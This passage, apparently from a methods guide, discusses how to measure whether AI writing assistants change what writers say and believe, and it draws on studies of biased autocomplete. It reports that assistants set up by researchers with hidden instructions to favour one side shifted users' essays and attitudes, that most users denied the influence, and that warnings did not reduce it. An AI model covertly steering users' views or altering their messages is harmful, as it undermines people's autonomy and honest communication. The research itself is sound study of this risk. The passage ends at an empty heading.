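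In two further studies, with 8,798 readers, Röttger and colleagues examined trust and persuasion. Readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing persuaded them more when it was more distortive. Neither result measures whether the message changed, because trust is an impression of the writer and persuasion is a change in the reader's own attitude. A letter could persuade the council because it accurately expressed what the resident meant. But the results help explain why people might knowingly accept a text that overstates their view.

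### Is the writer's own paragraph more accurate?

An unassisted draft is only an attempt to express what the writer means, so these differences from it are not necessarily distortions. The resident might leave out her strongest reason because she can't work out how to say it, or soften her opposition so much that a clerk thinks she is undecided. If the assistant then makes her sound firmer, it may have brought the letter closer to what she meant.

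Many writers would say that this happened to them. Among those who preferred the AI paragraph, 52.1% said that it better reflected their opinion. They might be right, so a difference between the paragraphs can't settle whether the AI changed their message. But they made this judgment after reading a fluent argument for their side, and people sometimes defend statements that contradict what they marked a few minutes earlier. Nearly half of those who preferred the AI paragraph did not give this reason, so preferring a text is different from finding it more accurate.

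A better test is to see which paragraph lets readers recover the rating that the writer gave beforehand. The following invented figures for four writers show why this can change the conclusion:

| Writer's rating beforehand | Readers of own paragraph | Readers of AI paragraph | Error with own | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| 35 | 38 | 24 | 3 | 11 |
| 65 | 62 | 76 | 3 | 11 |
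| 90 | 75 | 86 | 15 | 4 |
| Average | | | 9 | 7.5 |

The AI paragraphs make these writers look 12.5 points more extreme on average, but they also convey the writers' views slightly more accurately overall. The two writers with strong views had understated them, and the assistant corrected this. The two with mild views had expressed them well, and the assistant exaggerated them. Reporting only the shift in extremity would hide the benefit to the first pair, and reporting only the average error would hide the harm to the second, so researchers should break down results by the writer's starting position.

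Even this comparison could make the assistant look better than it is. Chang and colleagues found that people were often less definite about someone else's intentions than writers were about their own. If readers hesitate to use the ends of a scale, they will rate a writer at 90 as, say, a 75, however good the writing is, and a text that exaggerates the writer's view will move their ratings closer to 90. It also helps to check whether readers put the writers in the right order and can tell strong views from mild ones. In the table, readers of the writers' own paragraphs see a gap of 13 points between the person at 10 and the person at 35, while readers of the AI paragraphs see a gap of only 10.

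The choice of standard also affects the finding about inputs. The researchers compare the model's output with the writer's own paragraph, so it is unsurprising that the difference is smaller when the model is given that paragraph. When the model is given only the rating, it has the writer's stance as a number but none of their reasons. If the standard is how well readers recover that number, the model's paragraph might do better than the writer's own, even though the model supplied all the reasons in it.

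Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and report that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that the assistant was mostly correcting clumsy paragraphs. However, they give no figures for the comparison. They name confidence as an example and don't say whether they also compared the stance ratings. They therefore leave out the most important result for judging whether AI paragraphs misstate which side writers are on, or how strongly writers favour it.

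The data to calculate it should exist, since every writer gave a rating from 0 to 100 and about ten people judged the stance of each paragraph. But writers couldn't use the rating to express a condition like the resident's. They also gave it before writing their paragraphs, and some may have changed their minds as they wrote. A paragraph that differs from the earlier rating could therefore accurately state the writer's newer view. A second rating after writing would help show whether it does.

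## Reading the log of suggestions shown and accepted

Readers can report that the resident's letter seems to support the closure, but they can't tell whether she typed that support herself or accepted it as a suggestion. If the assistant runs inside her editor, a suggestion log will show which she did, because it records the time of every keystroke, every suggestion that appeared and what she did with it. It is much harder to work out from a log whether a suggestion changed what she would have said.

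### A short log, worked by hand

Suppose the resident's assistant favours the closure and proposes a continuation whenever she pauses. Before opening it, she recorded that she opposed the closure unless deliveries continued, and gave two reasons: her shopping comes by van, and there is nowhere else to unload. An invented log of three sentences might look like this:

| Time | She had typed | Suggestion shown | What she did |
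|---|---|---|---|
| 0:06 | My shopping comes | by van. | Accepted it |
| 0:15 | The closure | would make the street safer for children. | Ignored it and typed "would help children walking to school." |
| 0:41 | I | fully support the closure | Accepted it, deleted "fully" and typed ", with provision for deliveries." |

The finished text has 21 words. A researcher can take four measures from the log:

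- **Exposure:** she saw three suggestions, about her shopping, children's safety and her overall position.
- **Acceptance:** she accepted two of the three. They contained six words, of which five survive, or 24% of the text.
- **Edits after acceptance:** she deleted "fully", which makes her support less firm but leaves it in place.
- **Text written unaided after a suggestion:** she typed six words about children and four about deliveries.

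The 24% includes "by van", which was on her list before she started, and "support the closure", three words that contradict the position she recorded. The sentence about children contains no accepted text, but it makes a point that was missing from her list and had just been on her screen.

Exposure is the least certain of the four, because a suggestion can appear without the writer reading it. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that after a few sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Another typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

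### Accepted words and rejected ideas

Some accepted words are ones the writer was about to type. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022), 14 amateur writers in India thought aloud as they reviewed one film without an assistant and another with one that was biased towards praise or criticism. One writer, describing a dysfunctional family, accepted "trying to figure out" because they already had those words in mind, then finished the sentence differently from the assistant.

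The researchers also ran their models over reviews that people had written without suggestions. At each word, the models correctly predicted the next 0.3 or so words on average. This average can count the same word more than once, so the models predicted at most about 30% of the words. A writer who accepted only correct predictions could still have a substantial acceptance rate while writing exactly the review they would have written without suggestions.

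The rate can also miss influence. Another of the 14 was shown "but the writing is also pretty good", rejected the praise, and wrote that the writing of the film was weird. They later said that they had seen the word "writing" and thought they might as well cover it. The same person began by calling the film okay-ish, but became annoyed by the assistant's repeated praise and wrote "this movie is not good". A log would classify these suggestions as rejected, although the first supplied a topic and the repeated praise provoked a firmer opinion.

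Acceptance also depends on how much effort it takes. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students each received eight AI suggestions for revising a proposal, half of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones, while those who also had to write a justification accepted 41% and 86%. Students were assigned to the two groups at random, so the interface caused the drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions. A difference in acceptance rates between two writing tools can therefore reflect their interfaces more than their influence on writers.

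The log also depends on how the interface inserts suggestions. In a pilot for the film study, one key press inserted the whole suggestion, and writers often deleted the end of it. The researchers changed the key to insert one word at a time. Even if writers wanted exactly the same words in both versions, the first log would show many acceptances followed by deletions, while the second would show many partial acceptances.

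### Topics suggested and topics written

Bhat and colleagues analysed the logs of the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* to see whether the assistant influenced writers beyond the text they accepted. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. They were randomly assigned an assistant based on GPT-3 that argued for social media, one that argued against it, or no assistant.

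After removing damaged logs and sessions with extreme timings, the researchers had 1,291 sessions left. Of these, 423 used the positive assistant, 406 used the critical one and 462 used neither. A language model proposed topics for a sample of the sentences, software grouped them, and two researchers merged the groups into 20 topics, such as privacy, mental health, and friends and family. Another model then divided the suggestions and the writing into segments and assigned topics to them.

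People with an assistant accepted 31% of their text from it on average. The median writer accepted less, 28 words in an essay of 112. The researchers then compared the topics each person saw with the topics that person wrote about:

| | Whole essay | Self-written text only |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing about a topic, if the writer saw any suggestion on it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
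| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would otherwise mention addiction, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 raises the share to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 raises it to about 29%. The second column is more informative because accepting a sentence about addiction automatically puts the topic in the essay.

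The 19 replay interviews, with a separate group of participants, help explain how a suggestion could affect text people wrote themselves. The interviewer paused each replay at key moments and asked questions such as "What were you planning to write here?"

One participant had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, explaining that "they weren't wrong". Another already thought social media was harmful and said they would probably have given a different reason without the suggestions. A third said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. The assistant seems to have shifted the first participant's essay towards criticism, but to have changed only the reasons in the second participant's essay.

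These accounts are more convincing than topic matching alone because they include what the writer had planned. But the participants described those plans only afterwards, and 19 interviews can't show how common each case is.

### Which came first

An assistant that continues a writer's text gets many of its topics from the writer. If someone types "Teenagers feel lonely when", the next suggestion will probably be about loneliness. The log will then contain a suggestion and an essay that are both about loneliness, even if the suggestion had no effect.

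The team that ran the original experiment had this problem with opinions. They first placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model which side to argue. When participants argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions did too, so the team added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Human judges later found that 86% of the suggested full sentences supported the intended side, compared with only 62% of the suggestions that completed a sentence the participant had begun. A few words from the writer could still redirect the assistant despite both instructions.

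The hidden instructions specified a side but no topics, so writers probably had even more influence over the topics. Bhat and colleagues also added up suggestions and text over the whole session, so a suggestion about privacy counts as exposure even if it appeared after the writer had finished discussing privacy.

Popular topics create another difficulty. The models behind these figures relate writing on a topic to seeing suggestions about it, without adjusting for how common each topic is. Suppose 100 people write essays, and suggestions have no effect on any of them:

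| Topic | Wrote about it after seeing a suggestion | Wrote about it without seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Algorithms | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both topics together | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Within each topic, seeing a suggestion makes no difference. But in the bottom row, the odds are four times as high with a suggestion (1) as without one (0.25), because both the assistant and the writers favour friends and family. These invented numbers show that a figure as large as the real one, 3.97, could arise without any influence, though not that it did. An analysis should therefore compare people within the same topic.

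The word counts have a similar weakness. Someone who writes a longer essay usually pauses more often, sees more suggestions and writes more words on most topics, so some of the 4.43 words per suggestion may reflect the length of the essay. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal".

### Comparing the two assistants

The strongest evidence in these logs comes from comparing writers who were randomly assigned a critical or a positive assistant. Those given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those given the positive one wrote more about global connections. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users produced. Because the assignment was random, popular topics and the writers' own plans can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

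The positions in the essays differed too. People writing alone argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. In the original analysis, each assistant made its users about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue its side. (Attitudes in a later survey also moved towards the assistant's side, though less.)

Bhat and colleagues removed about 9% of sessions from the group that wrote alone but 17% from each assisted group, which slightly weakens the comparison between writing alone and writing with an assistant. If the assistant caused some of the unusual timings that led to removal, the remaining groups are no longer quite alike. The comparison between the two assistants is safer because both groups lost the same share of sessions.

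Even that comparison can't show which suggestions had the effect.

Writing about a suggested topic also doesn't mean agreeing with the suggestion. Two of the 19 interviewees argued the opposite of suggestions they disagreed with. One said that a suggestion "made me want to push back at it". If the resident had typed that the closure "would not make children any safer", her sentence would have received the same topic code as the one in which she conceded the point.

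For each passage that follows a suggestion, a coder can mark whether it makes the same claim as the suggestion, the opposite claim or a different claim on the same topic. An opposing claim may still show influence, since the resident might never have mentioned children otherwise. The suggestion would then have influenced what her letter discusses without moving her towards the assistant's position.

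### Separating form from content in the keystrokes

The edits a writer makes after accepting a suggestion need similar interpretation. In *Analysing revisions in online writing*, Haugaard and Jensen (2019) studied how Spanish journalists revised articles as they typed. Like Faigley and Witte, they ask whether a revision adds or removes information, and they count the content as changed only if readers could not infer that information from the rest of the text.

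One journalist had written about a fall in portfolio investments and went back to insert "net". Readers could not have known that the figure was net, so the insertion changed the content. Another journalist inserted "latest" where the text already implied it, which changed only the form.

A third writer typed the Spanish word for "in", replaced it with "since", and then typed a date. The log doesn't show whether she changed her mind about the facts or only about the wording, because the phrase was incomplete when she made the change. Haugaard and Jensen conclude that one can generally tell the effect of a revision from keystrokes alone only when the surrounding words already make sense. For other revisions, they recommend also having the writer think aloud or recall the moment afterwards.

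An accepted AI suggestion is often a complete phrase or sentence, so later edits to it are easier to interpret than changes to a half-typed thought.

Even a complete sentence can mislead, though. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues tried to weaken the claim "overall, social media is good for society" by deleting "overall", because they weren't sure that the positives outweighed the negatives. But deleting the word doesn't make the claim sound more doubtful, and may make it sound more certain. The log shows the edit, and the writer explained its purpose in the interview, but readers still have to judge whether it worked.

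Software can also make one edit look like several. One journalist deleted the beginning of a verb, typed "tomorrow" and then retyped the verb. Counting each operation separately would give one deletion and two insertions, although she had only added a word. Tian, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*, tested ways of grouping such fragments, using 113 pairs of student drafts rather than keystrokes. A simple rule that joined neighbouring changes scored 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect. General language models did no better when given only instructions and examples, while a model trained for the task reached 0.859. A researcher can reasonably start with the simple rule and check a sample by hand.

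Other classifications record what an editor did but not whether the meaning changed. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 logs of people editing scientific abstracts. They divided the logs into 3,941 bursts of editing, counting a new burst whenever someone paused for more than two seconds or moved to a distant part of the text. They sorted the bursts into expansion (28%), pruning (23%), substitution (30%) and restructuring (19%). Substitution would include both replacing "may" with "will", which changes the claim, and replacing "big" with "large", which does not.

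How people edit a text can also depend on whether they know AI wrote it. Among people with at least a master's degree, those who knew that AI had written an abstract restructured it less and substituted words more than those who didn't know. If people who know that a passage came from an assistant are reluctant to rework it, light editing is weak evidence that they agree with it.

### Withholding suggestions at random

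The most direct way to deal with reverse causation is to randomize whether a suggestion appears. At each pause, the software generates a suggestion and logs it, but shows it only half the time, at random. The hidden suggestions are generated from the writer's text in the same way as the visible ones, so researchers can use them to measure how often writers take up a suggested topic without seeing the suggestion.

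Suppose the assistant generates 400 suggestions about children's safety, shows 200 and hides 200. The writer's next sentence mentions children after 60 of the visible suggestions (30%) and after 36 of the hidden ones (18%). Showing the suggestions therefore raised the rate by about 12 percentage points. An analyst who had a log of only the visible suggestions would have attributed all 30% to the assistant.

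Welzel and Vincent (2026) used a related baseline in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They had 47 people read a short story and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They prepared a single suggestion for each task in advance, so it could not depend on what anyone typed, and compared every response with the suggestion for its task.

Embedding similarity was 0.642 for people who had not seen the suggestion and 0.676 for people who had, a difference that could be due to chance. Between the same two groups, vocabulary overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108, and agreement in positive or negative tone rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Nearly all of the embedding similarity was present even when people had not seen the suggestion, presumably because everyone was writing about the same story. Without that comparison group, 0.676 might have looked like strong evidence of influence.

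The existing logs would allow a check similar to one by Bhat and colleagues, who simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the people who wrote alone. Those suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds. The people with assistants had suggestions on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds, so the researchers concluded that these writers spent at least 37 seconds evaluating them.

Someone could extend this simulation from timing to topics by generating the suggestions that people writing alone would have seen. If the odds of writing about a topic were also three or four times as high after these unseen suggestions, the figure of 3.97 would be weak evidence of influence. It would be much stronger evidence if the odds hardly rose.

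Earlier suggestions can still influence a writer when the software withholds a later one. Some participants in the film study remembered ideas from suggestions they had rejected and used them later. If the resident saw a suggestion about children in the first minute, she may write about them in the third, just after the software has hidden a similar suggestion. The comparison would then underestimate the effect of the suggestions.

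A better way to measure lasting effects is to choose at random, before each person starts, which topics the assistant may raise with them. It is best to vary only a few topics. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that varying many features of generated content independently requires a large sample, because the features can interact.

### Asking for the next sentence first

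None of these designs shows what the resident was about to write. To find out, the editor can prompt her to enter what she plans to write next before it shows a suggestion. Suppose she has typed "The closure" and enters "would block my deliveries". If she then sees the suggestion about children and writes about children, the suggestion probably changed what she said. If she had entered "would be nicer for the school", the same log entry would show much less influence.

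The question needs an "I don't know yet" option. Bhat, Agashe and colleagues saw no writer replace an idea they already had with one from a suggestion, although many took the suggestion's phrasing. Writers with no idea ready were more open to the suggestions. The study had only 14 participants, so this is tentative, but suggestions may be most likely to affect the message when a writer would answer "I don't know yet".

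Asking interrupts the writer and, like recording her intention before she starts, may commit her to what she says. The editor can limit both effects by asking at only a few randomly chosen pauses, which also allows a comparison with the pauses where it didn't ask.

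## Questioning the writer afterwards

A log can show that the resident accepted the words "support the closure", but someone has to ask her whether she supports it. "Are you happy with the letter?" is a poor way to find out. She might say yes because she agrees with the letter, because it reads well, or because she wants to get on with her day. It is better to ask four separate questions, in this order:

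| What the researcher wants to know | Question | What she might answer |
|---|---|---|
| What she means to say now | With the letter closed: "What do you want the council to do, and why?" | "Keep the street open, unless vans can still get in." |
| Her attitude | "Do you think closing the street is a good idea?" | "It would be nice for the school, I suppose." |
| Whether the letter says what she means | With the letter open: "Is this what you wanted to tell the council?" | "Yes, it's very well put." |
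| Whether she thinks the assistant influenced her | "Did the suggestions change what you wrote, or what you think?" | "No, I only used it for the phrasing." |

One writer could easily give all four answers. A researcher who asked only the third question would conclude that the letter is accurate, although the writer's first answer contradicts this. The question about influence comes last because it reveals what the researcher is looking for.

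The third question works better when asked about each claim separately. The resident can mark each claim in the letter as one she means, one she means less firmly than the letter states it, or one she doesn't mean. The researcher can also add a claim that isn't in the letter. If the resident approves that one too, her other approvals are weaker evidence of what she meant.

Asking writers how much a text feels like their own can't answer any of the four questions, because people can feel more attached to a text while writing less of it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone and two other documents with AI suggestions. They rated their ownership of the documents written with suggestions 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale. Matching the suggestions to a sample of the writer's style raised ownership by about 0.43 points, but it also raised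 the share of AI text by five percentage points.

### A survey after writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, measured texts and attitudes separately. In this social media experiment, which produced the logs, 507 people wrote alone, 508 used the positive assistant and 491 used the critical one. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence took. The writers answered a survey that asked, among other things, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers didn't ask this straight after the writing task, so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

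Of the people who wrote alone, 35% said that social media was good for society. Among those with the positive assistant, 45% did.

To compare the survey with the texts, the researchers divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation. The resulting *effect size* was about 0.5 for the texts and 0.2 for the survey. The text score averages several sentences, while the survey score comes from one answer to a question with few options, and a cruder measure tends to give a smaller effect size even when the underlying change is the same. The two effect sizes therefore don't establish that people believed a little under half of what the assistant led them to write.

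Haste may explain some of the difference in the texts. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), essays finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 towards the assistant's side, compared with 0.20 for those that took four to six minutes. Hurried writers may have left in sentences they didn't believe. But people chose their own pace, so those who hurried may also have had weaker opinions to begin with.

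The researchers didn't ask participants for their opinion before writing, because stating one might have committed them to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. They had assigned the assistants at random, so these remembered opinions should have been about the same in every group. But the assistants had shifted them too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Subtracting each person's remembered opinion from their current one could have removed much of the measured effect on attitudes. Asking writers afterwards what they used to think is therefore a poor substitute for recording their opinions at the time.

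### Separating the assistant from its arguments

People might have changed their answers only because they read good arguments, which they could also have found in a leaflet. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people that tested this. Dolan (2026) describes both designs and interviews the lead author in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

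In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another used autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which was set up to favour testing and offered phrases of about 24 words. A third group wrote without autocomplete after reading a static list of the AI's arguments. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones.

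The answers ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". People who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than people who wrote alone. The static list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The assistant, this time GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. The attitudes of people who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people without it did not. Neither the warning nor the later explanation reduced the shift.

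Each part of the design deals with a different objection:

| Part of the design | Objection it answers | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A group that writes alone | Writing about the topic would have moved people anyway | Whether the arguments or the way they appeared had the effect |
| A static list of arguments | Reading the arguments would have had the same effect | Which difference between the list and the autocomplete matters |
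| Unrelated survey questions | People guessed the purpose and answered to suit it | Whether some guessed anyway |
| Opinions recorded weeks earlier | The groups differed from the start | Whether the shift lasts |
| Warnings | People moved only because nobody had told them about the bias | Whether a more specific warning would work |

The comparison with the static list is the most informative part, but it is easy to overinterpret. According to the abstract, the assistant works partly by leading people to put its views into their own writing. That may be right, but people saw the list before they began writing and could skim it once, while the autocomplete kept returning during the task with words that continued their own sentences. Reading the suggestions more often, or at better moments, could explain some of the extra effect. A researcher could test this by showing a fourth group the same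 suggestions at the same moments but disabling the key that inserts them.

The warnings may also have had a modest benefit that the experiment could have missed, because its 1,097 people were divided among several groups. But a writer who knows that an assistant is biased can't tell from that alone what she would have thought without it. If the resident learns that the suggestions favoured the closure, she still has to work out whether her new concern for the schoolchildren is a good point, a product of the bias, or both.

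### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among them. Williams-Ceci said in the interview that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could mean only that the average shifted when they were counted. That average could move by half a point even if none of them changed their attitudes, provided that the other 70% moved by about 0.7 points.

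Including people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions gives an intention-to-treat estimate, which correctly measures the effect of offering the assistant. Testing whether only seeing the suggestions changes attitudes requires a separate result for these people, but they chose to be in that group. In the earlier experiment, about one in four people accepted nothing, and people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less.

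This choice could hide an effect or create the appearance of one. Suppose people who write alone rate testing 3.0 on average, and the suggestions move the refusers from 2.6 to 2.9. The refusers would be 0.1 below the group that wrote alone, although they had moved 0.3 towards the assistant's side. If they had instead started at 3.4 and not moved, perhaps because they were confident supporters with their own arguments, they would appear to have moved 0.4.

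Recording opinions beforehand helps, because a researcher can then compare each person who refused suggestions with their own earlier answer. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because people who refuse suggestions may change their minds at a different rate from people who accept them, even when writing alone. Disabling the key that inserts suggestions for a random group would solve it, since nobody in that group could accept any.

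Even if the refusers did move, their own writing could still have played a part. Judging by the logs from the social media experiment, people sometimes type a suggested point in their own words.

### Asking about influence

Most participants in both experiments denied that the assistant had affected them. In the social media study, about 34% of those who already shared the assistant's opinion agreed that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", compared with about 20% of those who didn't. Roughly three-quarters of the assisted writers in the 2026 experiments called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

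Average shifts can't show that most people were wrong about whether the assistant influenced them. The positive assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points. If only one person in ten changed their answer, the other nine could truthfully say that the assistant had not changed theirs. Similarly, the half-point shift on the five-point scale could mean that everyone moved by half a point, or that one person in eight moved from 1 to 5 while nobody else moved. Without measuring each person's change, a researcher can't tell who denied an influence that occurred.

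The questions also combine things that can occur separately. A suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and an assistant can inspire an argument without changing the writer's thinking, for example by supplying a better reason for a view she already holds. The resident could answer more precisely if the researcher asked whether any suggestion gave her a reason she hadn't thought of, and then whether any changed what she wants the council to do.

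These questions should come on the same day, because people soon forget where their ideas came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people propose solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each one. A chatbot supplied half the ideas and half the sentences. A week later, participants saw each sentence again and said whether the underlying idea had been their own or had come with AI support. The estimated share of correct answers depended on who had done what:

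| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time. The 38% in the last row means that when participants had written a sentence themselves about the chatbot's idea, they usually claimed the idea as their own. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

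That row describes what happened when the resident ignored the suggestion about children's safety and typed her own version. A week later, she may sincerely remember the safety point as her own idea. A researcher who wants her account should replay the session for her soon after she finishes. Even then, the researcher should treat what she says as one piece of evidence.

### Why attitudes might move, and whether they stay moved

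Neither experiment followed people long enough to find out whether the shift lasts. That matters because the shift could have several causes, some of which hardly amount to a change of mind.

The simplest explanation is that a good argument persuaded the writer. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving there gradually. This is fairly weak evidence, since the assistant could suggest an argument the first time the writer paused, and we can't tell from a sentence's slant whether its writer believes it.

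Williams-Ceci names three other possibilities. In *cognitive dissonance*, people are uncomfortable about having written something that conflicts with their view, so they change the view. In *self-perception*, they infer what they think from what they wrote, which is most likely when they had no firm opinion. In *biased scanning*, writing for one side makes people think of that side's arguments, which are still on their minds when the survey begins. People might also report an attitude that matches their essay just to appear consistent.

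A survey a month later would help to separate these explanations. The expectations below follow from the explanations themselves, and neither experiment tested them:

| Explanation | What to expect after a month | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| A good argument | The shift lasts while the person remembers the argument and finds it convincing | Ask for reasons |
| Dissonance | The shift lasts if the person really changed their view to remove the conflict | See whether it is larger among people whose earlier view conflicted with their text |
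| Self-perception | The shift lasts if the person has adopted the view, and otherwise fades as they forget the text | Show a random half their texts again before the survey |
| Biased scanning | The shift fades as other arguments come back to mind | Have a random half list arguments on both sides first |
| Appearing consistent | The shift disappears when the person no longer connects the survey with the text | Have a different organisation run the survey |

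Delay alone doesn't distinguish some of these explanations from each other, so the additional checks are worth doing. If the shift has gone after a month, it could have come from biased scanning, self-perception or a wish to appear consistent. If it is still there, the person may have found a good argument or resolved a conflict.

A study that shows writers their old texts needs a separate comparison group, because rereading an argument can persuade someone again. This group could be other participants who read the same texts without having written them. If only the writers change their views, having written the text must contribute to the change.

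Dropout is the main practical problem. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, invited people back after only three days, with a chance of winning £30, and about half returned. The return rates were almost identical in the two groups compared, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have come back in each.

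### An attitude can change without the message, and the reverse

A researcher needs to measure both the writer's own opinion and the message the writer intends to convey, because the two can differ. The secretary of the residents' association, for example, privately welcomes the closure but has to write against it.

In the first case, her assistant softens "The association opposes the closure" to "The association has some concerns about the closure", and she skims the letter and sends it. The message has changed, because the council will no longer count the association as opposed. She still intends to report the members' vote, and her attitude is the same as before, so an attitude survey would not detect the change.

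Now suppose the suggestions include an argument she hadn't considered, that the closure would send lorries past the primary school, and it persuades her that the closure is a bad idea. The letter still says "The association opposes the closure", as she had always intended. Because her message and intention are the same, comparing drafts would not show that her attitude has changed.

The distinction between a changed attitude and a changed message is less obvious in the published experiments because the researchers asked people to write their own opinions. But a person might still write the critical essay they had planned and then answer the survey slightly more favourably. The half-point shift is evidence about attitudes, and we can't tell from it how many people sent a message they hadn't intended.

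### Restating the point and remembering the text

Asking the writer to restate her point without looking at the letter is the most direct check on what she means now. But if the resident says she supports the closure, she may only be repeating a sentence she has just read.

Repeating her letter helps the writer less if the researcher asks about a case it doesn't cover, because she has to answer from her own view. For example, the researcher could tell her that the council finds an exemption for deliveries impractical and ask what it should do. If she still thinks of herself as an objector, she will probably say that the street should stay open.

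People who wrote alone should restate their points too, because clumsy letters and restatements, as well as coders' mistakes, will produce some contradictions even without an assistant.

Asking people what they remember of their texts is a cruder test, but the results can be striking. Kewenig and colleagues had 297 people write two workplace documents with a chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work. For the first document, about half of them used an interface that made them specify their message, reader and goals, and then break the task into parts, before the AI drafted anything. Three days later, the researchers asked those who returned what each document had been about:

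| | Ordinary interface | Interface with planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the first document | 45.6% correct | 64.6% correct |
| Topic of the second document | 38.0% correct | 54.4% correct |

The marking was lenient, and people got credit even if they mixed up the order of the two topics. Even so, fewer than half of those who used the ordinary interface throughout could name what they had written about.

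The planning steps may have helped partly because people spent longer on the first document with them, about 28 minutes compared with 16 without. But nobody had the planning steps for the second document, and both groups spent about 11 minutes on it, yet those who had planned earlier still remembered its topic more often. Only 159 people returned, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Everyone in this study wrote with AI, so it can't show that the chatbot made people forget. They were paid to write about assigned subjects, and many made little effort. On the second document, about 40% pasted large parts of the task wording as their prompt. The resident will remember that she wrote about her own street, but she might not remember that her letter called the closure "a welcome step", so asking about that would better test whether she took in what she signed.

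Poor recall is evidence that a person gave the text little thought, but it doesn't prove that their attitude stayed the same. People can keep an opinion long after they have forgotten where they got it.

### What people decide afterwards

People can agree with a survey statement without acting on it, so a change in what they do would be stronger evidence. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 672 people read equally strong CVs from "Jennifer" and "John", applicants for a financial analyst job, and wrote about 150 words on each. Depending on the participant's group, the autocomplete suggested words about competence, words about warmth or neutral words for Jennifer. Its suggestions for John were always neutral.

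Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions they saw for Jennifer, and the descriptions changed as intended. Their decisions changed much less:

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Chose to hire Jennifer | Average salary for Jennifer | Average salary for John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 44% | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |
| Neutral | 41% | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warmth | 39% | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |

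The differences in hiring could easily be due to chance. The reduction in the salary gap could also be due to chance. The gap was $628 smaller with suggestions about competence than with neutral suggestions, but the reported statistics imply a standard error of about $450 for that difference. Liu and colleagues report that suggestions about competence eliminated the gap, because the remaining $356 was not statistically significant while the gaps in the other two groups were. The right test is whether the $628 difference is significant.

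One of the clearer effects was that fewer people said they would enjoy working with Jennifer after writing with the competence suggestions (126) than after writing with neutral ones (149).

The experiment is a useful warning that people can write a description without acting on it, but it is less useful as a model for testing lasting change. Participants made the decisions minutes after writing, and no candidate actually got a job or a salary. Participants' own evaluations also stayed on the screen while they rated the candidates' qualities, so they could have based those ratings on what the assistant had helped them write.

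For the street closure, a better test would give participants a real choice a few weeks later. The researchers could give everyone £5 to donate to the campaign either for or against the closure, then compare the donations of people who had the assistant with those of people who wrote alone. The two options should take equal effort, because a resident who still opposes the closure may not care enough to spend an evening at a council meeting.

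## Combining the measures: a worked example

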